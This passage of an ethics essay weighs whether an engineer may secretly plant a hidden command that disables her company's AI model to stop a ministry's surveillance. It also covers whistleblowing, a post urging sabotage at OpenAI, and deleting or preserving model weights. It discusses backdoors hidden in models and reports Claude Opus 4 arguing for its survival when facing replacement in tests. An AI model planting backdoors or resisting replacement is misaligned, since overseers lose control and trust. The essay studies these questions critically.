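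But if all five reason this way, none of them will ever act. She then can't tell what the others think from their inaction, so she has a reason to trust her own judgement again. The mathematical solution is for people who favour the action to take it only some of the time. With 15 people and the same 75% accuracy, each person who favours it should act with a probability of about 15%. The chance that somebody takes a harmful action is then about 43%, compared with 99% if everyone follows their own judgement. A majority vote would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

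An engineer is unlikely to settle a question of conscience by rolling a die. The comparison with voting is more useful because it shows how much she loses by keeping her plan secret.

*Rational unilateralists* is about people whose judgements are equally good, but insiders may see a danger before anyone else does. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people who did great good by acting alone, including Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who made his colleagues wash their hands. It also lists Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Ellsberg too, and concede that their principle might not have improved history overall, but they suspect that people remember the successes of lone dissenters better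 than the failures.

A commenter on *Mostly Good* pointed out that the curse assumes everyone is acting for the common good. Many of the people who kept the Pentagon Papers secret were involved in what the papers revealed. The engineer's colleagues may own shares in a company about to win a large contract, so their silence is weaker evidence than it looks. They may also not have seen what she has. She can find out by showing the contract to a colleague whose judgement she respects, and if he reads it and isn't worried, she should take that seriously.

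Ellsberg and Semmelweis also differ from her in that they presented their evidence to others, who could check and reject it. Nobody can check the reasons for a hidden command until somebody finds it, and by then it may already have done damage.

### Whether disabling the model would help

Sabotage can be worthwhile even if it only delays the ministry. A few months might let some dissidents leave the country or give journalists time to find out about the plan. Saunders mentions two cases where sabotage held back a dangerous programme. During the Second World War, the Allies attacked the production of heavy water, a material needed for some nuclear reactors, in occupied Norway. Later, a malicious program called Stuxnet damaged Iran's nuclear programme.

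These operations worked partly because their targets were hard to replace. But a ministry that loses one language model can license another or download an open-weight one, and may need only a few days to switch. Governments also carried out both operations, and their intelligence services could find out whether they had worked. The engineer could not find out, and she would have trouble even getting her phrase into the ministry's copy. Saunders would not condone sabotaging AI today, or sabotage by anyone other than a government. Even for a government, he considers it only as a possible alternative to a dangerous race against someone reckless.

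She might reply that her company's model is much better than any other the ministry could get, so losing it would matter. That may be true for a while, but a worse model would not necessarily be better for the public. With a model that made more mistakes, the ministry might miss some dissidents and arrest more people who had never criticised it. Deliberate errors in the original model could have the same effect, while gibberish would at least avoid that danger.

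Suppose she is 60% sure that the ministry will misuse the model, and gives her command a 10% chance of stopping it if so. Her command then has a 6% chance of preventing the harm. That could still be enough to justify it if the harm is very grave and the command has almost no downside, but 6% is far lower than "disabling the model would prevent it" implies.

### Refusing, objecting, resigning and speaking out

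Sabotage is hard to justify if something less harmful would work as well. The simplest alternative is to refuse to work on the ministry's version of the model. Refusing is honest and harms nobody, but it may achieve little, because her manager can give the work to someone else. If several people with rare skills refuse together, the company may have to reconsider.

Objecting inside the company can also work. When OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous abilities into levels of risk, Saunders was disturbed that the first draft did not commit the company to withholding models at the highest level. He and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit to not releasing models at the two highest levels unless it could reduce the risk, and the company did so. But the chief executive still had the most say in whether a model was safe enough, and Saunders felt that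 people in power ignored his other proposals. He eventually resigned. He calls leaving the "safest default option" for people who can no longer uphold their principles where they work.

The engineer can withdraw her own work by resigning, but the ministry keeps the model. Her resignation is more useful if she can say why she left, and companies have tried to prevent this. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. *OpenAI exodus* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024, gave up shares worth 85% of his family's wealth to avoid signing. Saunders says that OpenAI took steps to undo the agreements only after they became public and drew objections from inside and outside the company. Publicity therefore changed the company's behaviour without anyone sabotaging its products, although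 a government contract would be much harder to change than these agreements were.

A public letter spreads the risk among its signers and lets the engineer see whether her colleagues agree with her. It can also fail completely. In 1945 Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition, organised by the physicist Leo Szilárd, asking President Truman to tell Japan the terms of surrender before using atomic weapons. According to Saunders, the petition never reached Truman, and the general in charge of the project responded by looking for evidence that Szilárd had broken the law.

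If she can't persuade the company, she can take her evidence to a regulator or a journalist. Kumar and Santoro, in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, define whistleblowing as disclosing information from an organisation in order to reveal misconduct, or a violation of democratic procedures, that endangers the public interest. Whistleblowers break confidences and may damage their employers, so philosophers have tried to say when they should do it. The best-known conditions come from the business ethicist Richard De George. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes three conditions under which engineers may go public about the safety of a product:

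- The product will do serious and considerable harm.
- They have told their superiors about their concerns.
- If their immediate superiors did nothing, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

De George thinks engineers have a duty to go public only if they also have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* softens the rule on internal channels. A whistleblower need only use as many as is reasonable, given the danger to others and to herself. In this version, it also matters whether she can prevent the harm without unreasonable sacrifice.

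The engineer in the original story would not meet De George's conditions even for speaking out, because she never told her managers. It seems reasonable to ask more of a saboteur than of a whistleblower, since a whistleblower leaves the decision to others, and journalists or officials may find out that her claims are false before anyone acts on them. A saboteur acts on her own claims, so she should need convincing evidence and a good chance of success for sabotage to be permissible at all.

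De George wrote about unsafe products, whereas the ministry's model might work perfectly and still do harm. An ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) faced a similar problem when an engineer complained of wasteful defence spending. The board thought it too narrow to dismiss the case just because nobody's health or safety was at stake. Mass arrests harm public welfare much more clearly than wasted money does, so it would be odd to exclude them.

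The engineer also has to think about what will happen to her. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, notes that employers often demote, bully or dismiss whistleblowers, some of whom go to prison. He asks whether whistleblowing is therefore beyond the call of duty.

American law still gives AI employees patchy protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect AI companies' current and former employees and contractors from retaliation for reporting what they reasonably believe is a security weakness or a violation. A company would commit a violation if, for example, it broke federal law on AI or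 failed to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. If the ministry is foreign and its surveillance is legal there, the engineer might struggle to show that her company had broken American law, and would have to argue that it had ignored a danger to the public.

A second federal proposal has also moved slowly. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes a draft "Great American AI Act", released in June 2026, that included protections for whistleblowers. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that its sponsors then split it into separate bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September. California's 2025 law on large AI developers protects some employees who report dangers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, and it is aimed at catastrophes such as more than 50 deaths in one incident. It may well not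 cover an engineer who trains models and objects to political arrests.

She could reply that these gaps leave her with no safe alternative. If journalists in her country cannot publish, the courts obey the ministry and the arrests begin next week, she may have exhausted the other means. But a lack of legal protection is not by itself a reason to prefer sabotage. Sabotage is a crime in most places and whistleblower laws are unlikely to protect it, so it looks safer only if she expects not to get caught.

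### Whether the damage is proportionate

At first sight this is her easiest premise. A prisoner's years in jail are lost permanently, whereas the company can usually restore a disabled model from a copy. If she compares the company's lost revenue with the dissidents' freedom, the revenue clearly matters less.

The comparison is less favourable when it includes the hospital and the other customers, who could also lose the model and are not responsible for what the ministry does. The model itself may also be valuable, apart from what its owners earn from it. She also has to weigh a risk that begins as soon as she plants the command against a benefit that, on the figures above, has a 6% chance of happening.

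If the company made a separate version for the ministry and she interfered only with that one, she would avoid harming the hospital, and her argument would be considerably better. But if her command were discovered, it could still harm other developers. Officials who warn of hidden backdoors, as the Pentagon did about Claude, could cite it with some justification whenever a company refused a contract on moral grounds.

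### Whether creating the model gives her the right

Helping to build the model more plausibly gives the engineer a special responsibility to stop it than a special right to do so, though she may feel she has that right. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* describes the philosopher Michael Davis's argument that whistleblowers' obligations come mainly from their complicity in wrongdoing, not from their ability to prevent harm. On this view, it matters that the ministry would be using her work, because that would make her complicit in the plan in a way that a stranger who learned of it would not be.

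Complicity gives a developer a good reason to stop helping and to tell people what she knows, but it doesn't show that she has the right to damage something that now belongs to others. A carmaker can recall a dangerous car, but a mechanic at the factory has no right to fit a hidden device that stops the engine. An Oxford University Press publication also mentions the view that whistleblowing is right whenever it increases people's autonomy. That view wouldn't justify a secret command either, because the command makes a decision for people instead of giving them information to decide for themselves, as a public warning does.

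Professional ethics gives some support to a developer who sabotages an AI system to protect the public. *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, a textbook chapter, describes protecting and promoting public welfare as the core moral commitment of engineers and computer scientists, and says that their responsibilities go beyond what the law requires. The Code of Ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society for computing professionals, seems to permit some unauthorised action, since members are to access computing resources only when authorised or when "compelled by the public good". Under the code's guidance, a professional may in exceptional circumstances use unauthorised access to disrupt a malicious system, as long as she takes extraordinary precautions to avoid harming others.

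The clause fits a network of hijacked computers that criminals use to attack hospitals much better than it fits a general-purpose language model. That network has no legitimate users, whereas the engineer's model has many, whom the same guidance would require her to protect. She also already has permission to use her company's systems, but her problem is that she wants to use it for something her employer would forbid.

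Other parts of the ACM code count against her. Under the code, professionals should be honest about what their systems can do and where they may fail, which is impossible if she hides a command. If leaders ignore a serious risk, whistleblowing may be necessary under the code. Professionals may also break a rule for a compelling ethical reason, but they should accept responsibility for doing so, and an engineer who hopes that nobody will ever find out has not done that.

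Another objection is that nobody gave the engineer the authority to decide. Saunders thinks that people who make dangerous decisions should seek the broadest and most legitimate authority they can, and should not give power to people whom nobody can hold accountable. The engineer might answer that the ministry has even less right to decide for its victims, who never agreed to the surveillance. This reply is fair if the ministry serves a dictatorship, but weaker if the country has elections and independent courts, because its citizens have a way to stop the ministry themselves. In either case, the ministry's lack of authority does not give her authority over the hospital, just as Terry Childs's low opinion of his managers did not give him authority over San Francisco's network.

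### Secrecy and civil disobedience

People who break the law on principle often describe what they do as civil disobedience. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls defined it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious act against the law, usually meant to change a law or a government policy. He thought people who did this should accept the legal consequences, because acting openly and taking the punishment shows that they respect the law in general and are appealing to the public's sense of justice.

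The engineer's hidden command is not civil disobedience in this sense. She appeals to nobody, and her plan depends on not accepting the consequences. Seth Vargo came closer when he deleted his code and publicly explained why, although he had the advantage of controlling the code.

Candice Delmas, in *A Duty to Resist* (2018), argues that uncivil disobedience, which may be secret, evasive, offensive or even violent, can be justified. In her view, the usual reasons for obeying the law, such as fairness, justice and the duty to help people in danger, can also require people to break it when institutions are seriously unjust. For example, the people who secretly helped slaves escape from the American South could not have announced their plans without betraying those they were trying to save, and few would now say that they should have handed themselves in afterwards.

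If Delmas is right, the comparison with civil disobedience fails because the engineer acts in secret, but her secrecy does not settle whether the act is wrong. She may have an equally good reason for it, since the ministry would remove a command it knew about. She may also have a real duty to help people in danger.

The people who helped slaves escape also acted in secret, but they deceived slaveholders and the officials who served them, and they could see whether the person they were helping had reached safety. The engineer deceives her colleagues and every customer, most of whom have done nothing wrong, and she may never learn whether she helped anyone. Delmas defends disobedience against serious injustice, so anyone who applies that defense to the engineer has to explain why the hospital should bear some of the harm of resisting the ministry.

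The length of the secrecy also matters. Suppose the company still runs the model on its own servers, an engineer has seen it choosing people to be arrested that night, and her managers know and refuse to stop it. If she switches it off and immediately tells everyone what she did and why, she is acting on a danger she can see, the damage is easy to undo, and others can judge her reasons the next morning. She has still broken the rules, and the company may turn the model back on within the hour, but each of the five premises is much easier to defend here than for a command hidden months earlier.

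### The call to stop doing good work at OpenAI

In 2026, a dispute over OpenAI's agreement to supply the US military raised some of the same questions about a real company. *OpenAI employees*, a LessWrong post published soon after the agreement, accused OpenAI of agreeing to help with automated weapons and mass surveillance that Anthropic had refused to support. OpenAI's leaders described their deal as similar to the one Anthropic had wanted, and the post called that description a lie.

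The post argued that OpenAI's staff were obliged only to stop doing good work, not to resign, as many people were telling them to do. It suggested that they overlook bugs, pretend to spend time reviewing AI-written code, ignore an unplugged cable or a water leak, and devote themselves to office politics. It also suggested that they could blame a colleague who had recently left if something went wrong.

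Several readers objected to the dishonesty. One argued that every agreement contains an unwritten promise not to use it to harm the other side, and that employees lead their colleagues to expect, every day, that they are on the same team. An employee who objects to the company can leave, which this reader considered much easier to justify than staying and secretly making things worse. Another reader distinguished between trying to do good for people (benevolence) and keeping commitments even to people one does not care about (trustworthiness). Someone who breaks her commitments whenever she thinks the cause is good may still be benevolent, but nobody can safely rely on her, and she may be too quick to decide that what suits her is good for everyone.

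Defenders of the post replied that a job is an exchange of particular work for pay, and that an engineer does not promise to advance the company's interests in every way she can. They also argued that OpenAI had broken its side of the bargain first, by recruiting people to a charitable project for the benefit of humanity and then turning towards profit and military work. The first critic accepted this as a legitimate point but said that anyone calling for sabotage needed to make it from the start, because without it people could use the same argument against any unpopular company.

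The argument about broken promises is sound but incomplete. Staff owe less loyalty to a company that has misled them about the purpose of their work, but they still owe something to the people who use its products. Those users made no promises about the company's mission and may be hurt by a bug that somebody chose to ignore.

Another reader doubted that the plan would achieve its aim, because if OpenAI fell behind, Google DeepMind or xAI might take the lead and be no more careful. Doing poor work on AI safety would be especially harmful. Supporters could answer that slowing one leading company reduces the pressure on the others, which might then be more cautious. Nobody in the discussion had much evidence about how the remaining companies would react, so the employees would be accepting a definite harm for an uncertain benefit, much as the engineer would.

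The most useful comment distinguished working to rule from sabotage. Workers who work to rule do only what their contracts require. They don't have to lie, and their managers can see that work has slowed and can negotiate with them or replace them. The commenter thought working to rule was probably justified if an employer was evil, but had doubts about anything worse, such as planting backdoors in code or getting competent colleagues fired.

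By this standard, some of the post's suggestions are harmless and others are not. An employee who stops volunteering for extra projects deceives nobody, but one who does not report a serious bug she has seen, or claims to have reviewed code she never read, is sabotaging the product under the definition used here. She may also do more harm than she intends, because she does not choose which bugs reach the public or whom they hurt. A bug she lets through might slow down a military contract, but it might just as easily expose users' private conversations.

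A planted command can be easier to defend than deliberately bad work in one respect, because its author can try to limit whom it affects. But it requires more deliberate deception, and it can disable a working product all at once. It is also harder to undo. An employee who has been working badly can change her mind and start working properly, and her colleagues can find and fix most of the bugs in their normal work. The engineer's command stays in the model after she resigns or learns she was wrong about the ministry. By then she may no longer have the access to remove it, and she would have to confess to get anyone else to do it.

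## Destroying a technology or preserving it

Suppose the hypothetical engineer takes her evidence to her managers instead of hiding a command, and they believe her. The company runs the model on its own servers and has never handed over the weights, so it controls every copy. It could close the ministry's account, but the ministry might come back under another name, so the managers consider three other options. They could keep selling access and watch their customers closely, close the service and store the weights offline, or close the service and delete the weights. Closing the service would stop the ministry whether or not the weights are deleted, so the managers need a separate reason to delete them.

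### What deletion adds

Once a company deletes every copy of a model's weights, nobody can steal the model, a new owner can't bring it back to make money, and a government can't order the company to hand it over. Managers who don't trust their successors may want to delete the weights for these reasons alone.

Closing the service also takes the model away from people who use it well. The hospital may have to return to slower methods or quickly find another supplier. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that even when a company retires a model routinely, users have to move to a new version and researchers can no longer compare the old model with later ones. Plenty of notice reduces the harm to users, but the company may not want to give the ministry any.

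If the company deletes the weights, it also destroys evidence. The ministry may already have used the model to choose people to arrest, and lawyers for those people may want to run it again to show how it treated their clients' messages. Researchers may want to learn why it was so good at picking out dissidents, so they can test other models for the same ability. The company could write a report before deleting the model, but the report would cover only the questions people had thought of by then.

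An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations fit together. Say the model is worth 100 units to its honest users over five years, serious misuse would do 1,000 units of harm, and closing the service costs 20 units in disruption. Let m be the chance of serious misuse if the company keeps selling access, s the chance that somebody steals the stored weights and misuses them, and R the value of still having the weights. Then

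continued use = 100 − 1,000m

sealed storage = R − 1,000s − 20

permanent deletion = −20.

R has two parts. The company sees a 20% chance of finding a safe way to reopen the service, which would be worth 100, so the first part is 20. The second part is what researchers could learn, which the company values at 10, so R is 30.

| Chance of misuse (m) | Chance of theft (s) | Value of keeping the weights (R) | Continued use | Sealed storage | Permanent deletion |
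|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 30 | 50 | 0 | −20 |
| 20% | 1% | 30 | −100 | 0 | −20 |
| 20% | 5% | 30 | −100 | −40 | −20 |
| 20% | 5% | 60 | −100 | −10 | −20 |

When misuse is unlikely, keeping the model running is the company's best choice. When misuse is more likely, storage is best if the weights are safe from theft, and deletion is best if they aren't. In the last row, the company raises its estimate of the chance of reopening the service to 50%. This increases R to 60 and makes storage the best choice again, despite the risk of theft.

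The choice between storage and deletion doesn't depend on m. Storage is better whenever R is more than 1,000 times s, the chance of theft, so if R is 30, s has to be below 3%. Evidence of the ministry's plans is therefore a good reason to cut off its access, but it is a reason to delete the model only if the ministry might also steal the weights or force the company to release them. A government could do either. Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions, and a ministry that arrests dissidents might carry out such a threat.

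The risk of theft also builds up over time, so if it is 1% a year, it is almost 10% over ten years. But an old model would probably be much less useful to a thief by then, because better ones would be easy to get. The company can also reconsider every year and delete the weights if storing them becomes too dangerous, whereas it can't reverse a deletion.

Nobody could supply real numbers with much confidence. A single total also hides that hospital patients would get many of the benefits while dissidents would suffer most of the harm.

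### How long it takes others to catch up

The example assumes that the ministry can't get an equivalent model elsewhere. If it can download one four months later, closing the service prevents only four months of misuse, whether or not the company deletes the weights.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. It compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the highest-scoring open model and the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better.

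This standard is generous because Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of repeated calculations, each using a different random sample of the test results. If Epoch required a higher score outright, the gap would be six months. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored about 152. That was slightly above GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August and which scored 150, but well below GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi and scored 158.

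The result of the example changes if the hospital and the ministry both get a replacement after four months. If the chance of misuse is 20% and the benefits and harms are spread evenly over the five years, continued use does a net 100 units of harm over 60 months, or about 1.7 a month. A four-month interruption therefore prevents about 7 units of harm, but the disruption causes 20. The interruption would have to last more than a year to be worthwhile.

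Harm may not be spread so evenly, though. A four-month delay could prevent nearly all the harm if the ministry wants the model for the month before an election, but it prevents very little if the ministry is building a system it will use for decades.

Epoch's figure may be far too high for this case because it compares the best open models with the best closed ones. The engineer's model may not be among the best, and sorting messages by their politics may not require one that is. The ministry might therefore be able to switch to another model within days.

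The figure may also be too low. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their scores on public tests. Epoch also can't measure models that the leading companies have built but not released. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

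The gap between open and closed models also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later estimates of six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture. In 2026 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put the gap in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, based on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model. Its earlier tests had put the gap at six to ten months. CAISI, an American government centre that tests AI, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber work at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

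None of these tests measures how well a model finds dissidents, and they may not show how models perform in practice. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, points out that standard tests run models with a few simple tools, without the specialised software that developers train them to use. An average from early 2026 also can't predict whether companies will keep publishing their best weights.

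### Who has the right to destroy a model

Roman law let owners destroy their property. American law has become less tolerant of destruction, as Strahilevitz explains in *The Right To Destroy* (2005). For well over a century, legal dictionaries defined an owner as someone who could do as he pleased with his property, "even to spoil or destroy it". *Black's Law Dictionary* dropped those words in 1999. If a woman's will orders her house demolished, a court will probably prevent it. *The Government's Right to Destroy* (2015) lists other obstacles to demolishing a building, including zoning, arson laws and historic preservation rules.

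Courts object to destruction mainly because it wastes things that other people could use. Strahilevitz accepts preventing waste as a legitimate aim but thinks courts give it too much weight. In his view, a right to destroy can protect privacy, let people make a point, and encourage them to create things and take risks. This last argument applies quite well to AI, because a company that had to keep every model it trained might be reluctant to train a dangerous one, even for research into making such models safer.

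Strahilevitz defends only sole owners who destroy their own property, and expressly excludes people who destroy someone else's. His argument therefore does not cover an engineer who deletes her employer's model, even though she helped to create it, but she would be free to delete a model she had built at home for herself. Living owners rarely destroy valuable things, because they bear the loss themselves. If the engineer is wrong about the ministry, however, most of the loss falls on the company and its customers.

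The company has the strongest claim to decide, since it normally owns the model, but the law and its own promises limit what it may do. It may have agreed to serve the hospital for three years. If arrested dissidents have sued, destroying the model could also be illegal in many countries because the model is evidence in their case.

A customer that pays for access to a hosted model generally has only the rights in its contract. A hospital, for example, could negotiate a year's notice before the model is withdrawn, or insist that a neutral third party hold a copy of the weights in case the company closes. The third party's copy would protect the hospital's patients, but the company could no longer delete every copy by itself. A customer with its own copy can normally stop using it or delete it, but can't make that decision for anyone else.

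The public doesn't own the model either, but it can use the law, even to ban the destruction of important models. Strahilevitz is replying partly to Joseph Sax, a law professor who wanted to stop owners from destroying works of art, antiquities and important new buildings. Someone could similarly argue that a historically important model should outlive its owner's interest in it. But a model, unlike a painting, could be dangerous if stolen and could help someone build another. The public can also use the law to make a company delete a model.

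### When a government agency orders deletion

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models because of how they obtained the training data. One of its best-known cases involved Everalbum, whose app, Ever, stored people's photographs. The FTC alleged that the company had promised not to use facial recognition unless users turned it on, but turned it on automatically for most of them. It also alleged that Everalbum had kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them.

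Everalbum settled with the FTC, whose commissioners approved the final order by four votes to none on 6 May 2021. The company had to delete the photographs from closed accounts, along with the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos. According to *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), an article by the law firm Mintz, it had ninety days to delete the models, and in January 2022, under its new name, Paravision, it reported that it had done so. Mintz concludes that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms, but the evidence is the company's own report, and a regulator would find it hard to check that nobody had kept a copy.

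Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the order made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception". The World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement* quotes his complaint that the FTC had previously let companies that broke data protection law keep technology that got much of its value from the data. A company that has to give back the data but can keep the model has little reason to obey the law next time.

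Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review one another's work, lists similar FTC orders from Cambridge Analytica in 2019 to Avast in 2024. These orders would be of little use against the engineer's ministry because they punish a company for how it got its data, regardless of what a customer plans to do with the model. A dangerous model built on properly licensed text would not qualify for deletion.

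Deletion can also be too severe. Singer and Goodyear explain in *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data* that the Everalbum order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the photographs. A similar order, read literally, could make a company delete a model trained on a billion lawful pictures and ten unlawful ones. According to Jotwell, Daniel Wilf-Townsend's *The Deletion Remedy* (2025) accepts that deletion has benefits but criticises its potentially disproportionate consequences. Christina Lee argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that regulators should ask whether deletion responds to the harm and how it affects everyone in the supply chain. Under her test, regulators would consider the effect on the hospital, even though it had no part in the company's misconduct.

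The FTC may be losing interest in ordering companies to delete data and algorithms. On 30 March 2026 it announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas, which it accused of sharing users' personal information despite promising to protect it. The order bars them from misrepresenting how they collect and disclose data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). The same day, Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that people see deleting data and algorithms as one of "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule it out. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* took this as a sign that the agency might stop ordering deletion.

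A company may still delete its models after such a case. Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, received about three million OkCupid user photographs in 2014. In April 2026 it said it had deleted them and the models it had trained on them, although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing (The Next Web, *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*).

### Anthropic's promise to keep its models

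On 4 November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number, so the company has to retire old ones to make room for new ones. Storing weights costs far less than running them. The company says that keeping the weights ensures it isn't "irreversibly closing any doors".

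Anthropic gives four reasons for worrying about retiring models. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable, and researchers can still learn from old models. The third reason is safety. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its survival when it faced replacement, especially by a model with different values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but misbehaved when the test offered none. Anthropic hopes that models will find retirement less concerning if it treats retired models better. That is plausible, but the announcement gives no evidence that a promise to store the weights changes how a model behaves. The last reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that retirement might matter to the models themselves.

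People can't use a model that sits in an archive. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, praised the promise as more than he had seen from other AI companies, but said Anthropic still needed a practical way to give people access to old models. Anthropic has since done this for one model, Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its website and, on request, to software developers, according to its post *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It has not promised to do the same for every model.

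In the document that describes the character and values it wants Claude to have, Anthropic writes that it will preserve model weights "except in extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete them. An order like the one against Everalbum would presumably qualify. It is less clear whether Anthropic would delete an old model that it judged for itself to be too dangerous to keep. A permanent archive also has to stay secure for as long as the company exists, and every retired model adds another set of weights that could be stolen.

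### Whether a model has interests of its own

If a model has preferences or experiences that matter morally, deleting it might wrong the model as well as its users. Anthropic considers Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain" but thinks the question is serious enough to justify some caution. It suggests thinking of retirement as a potential pause, because it could revive a stored model later if it learned that doing so was right. It also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, though it doesn't promise to act on them.

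Nobody has established that any AI system has interests. A model's requests to survive may only be imitations of the people in its training text, and its developer also trains it to talk about itself in particular ways. Anthropic admits that the interview setting and a model's trust in the company can bias the answers. The answers it has published are mild in any case. Claude Sonnet 3.6's were generally neutral about its retirement, and Opus 3's described it as at peace with its own. Even if a model has interests while it is running, it isn't obvious that deleting a file nobody is using would harm it.

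This uncertainty makes little difference in the numerical example. Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance that deletion would wrong the model, and counts that wrong as 200 units. This adds 2 to R, so storage is better than deletion as long as the chance of theft is below 3.2%, instead of 3%. The difference would be much larger for somebody who thought the model likely had interests. But at a probability of 1%, the model's possible interests justify a small precaution, such as keeping a file that is easy to protect, and would rarely outweigh a serious risk that someone will steal the file and use it against people.
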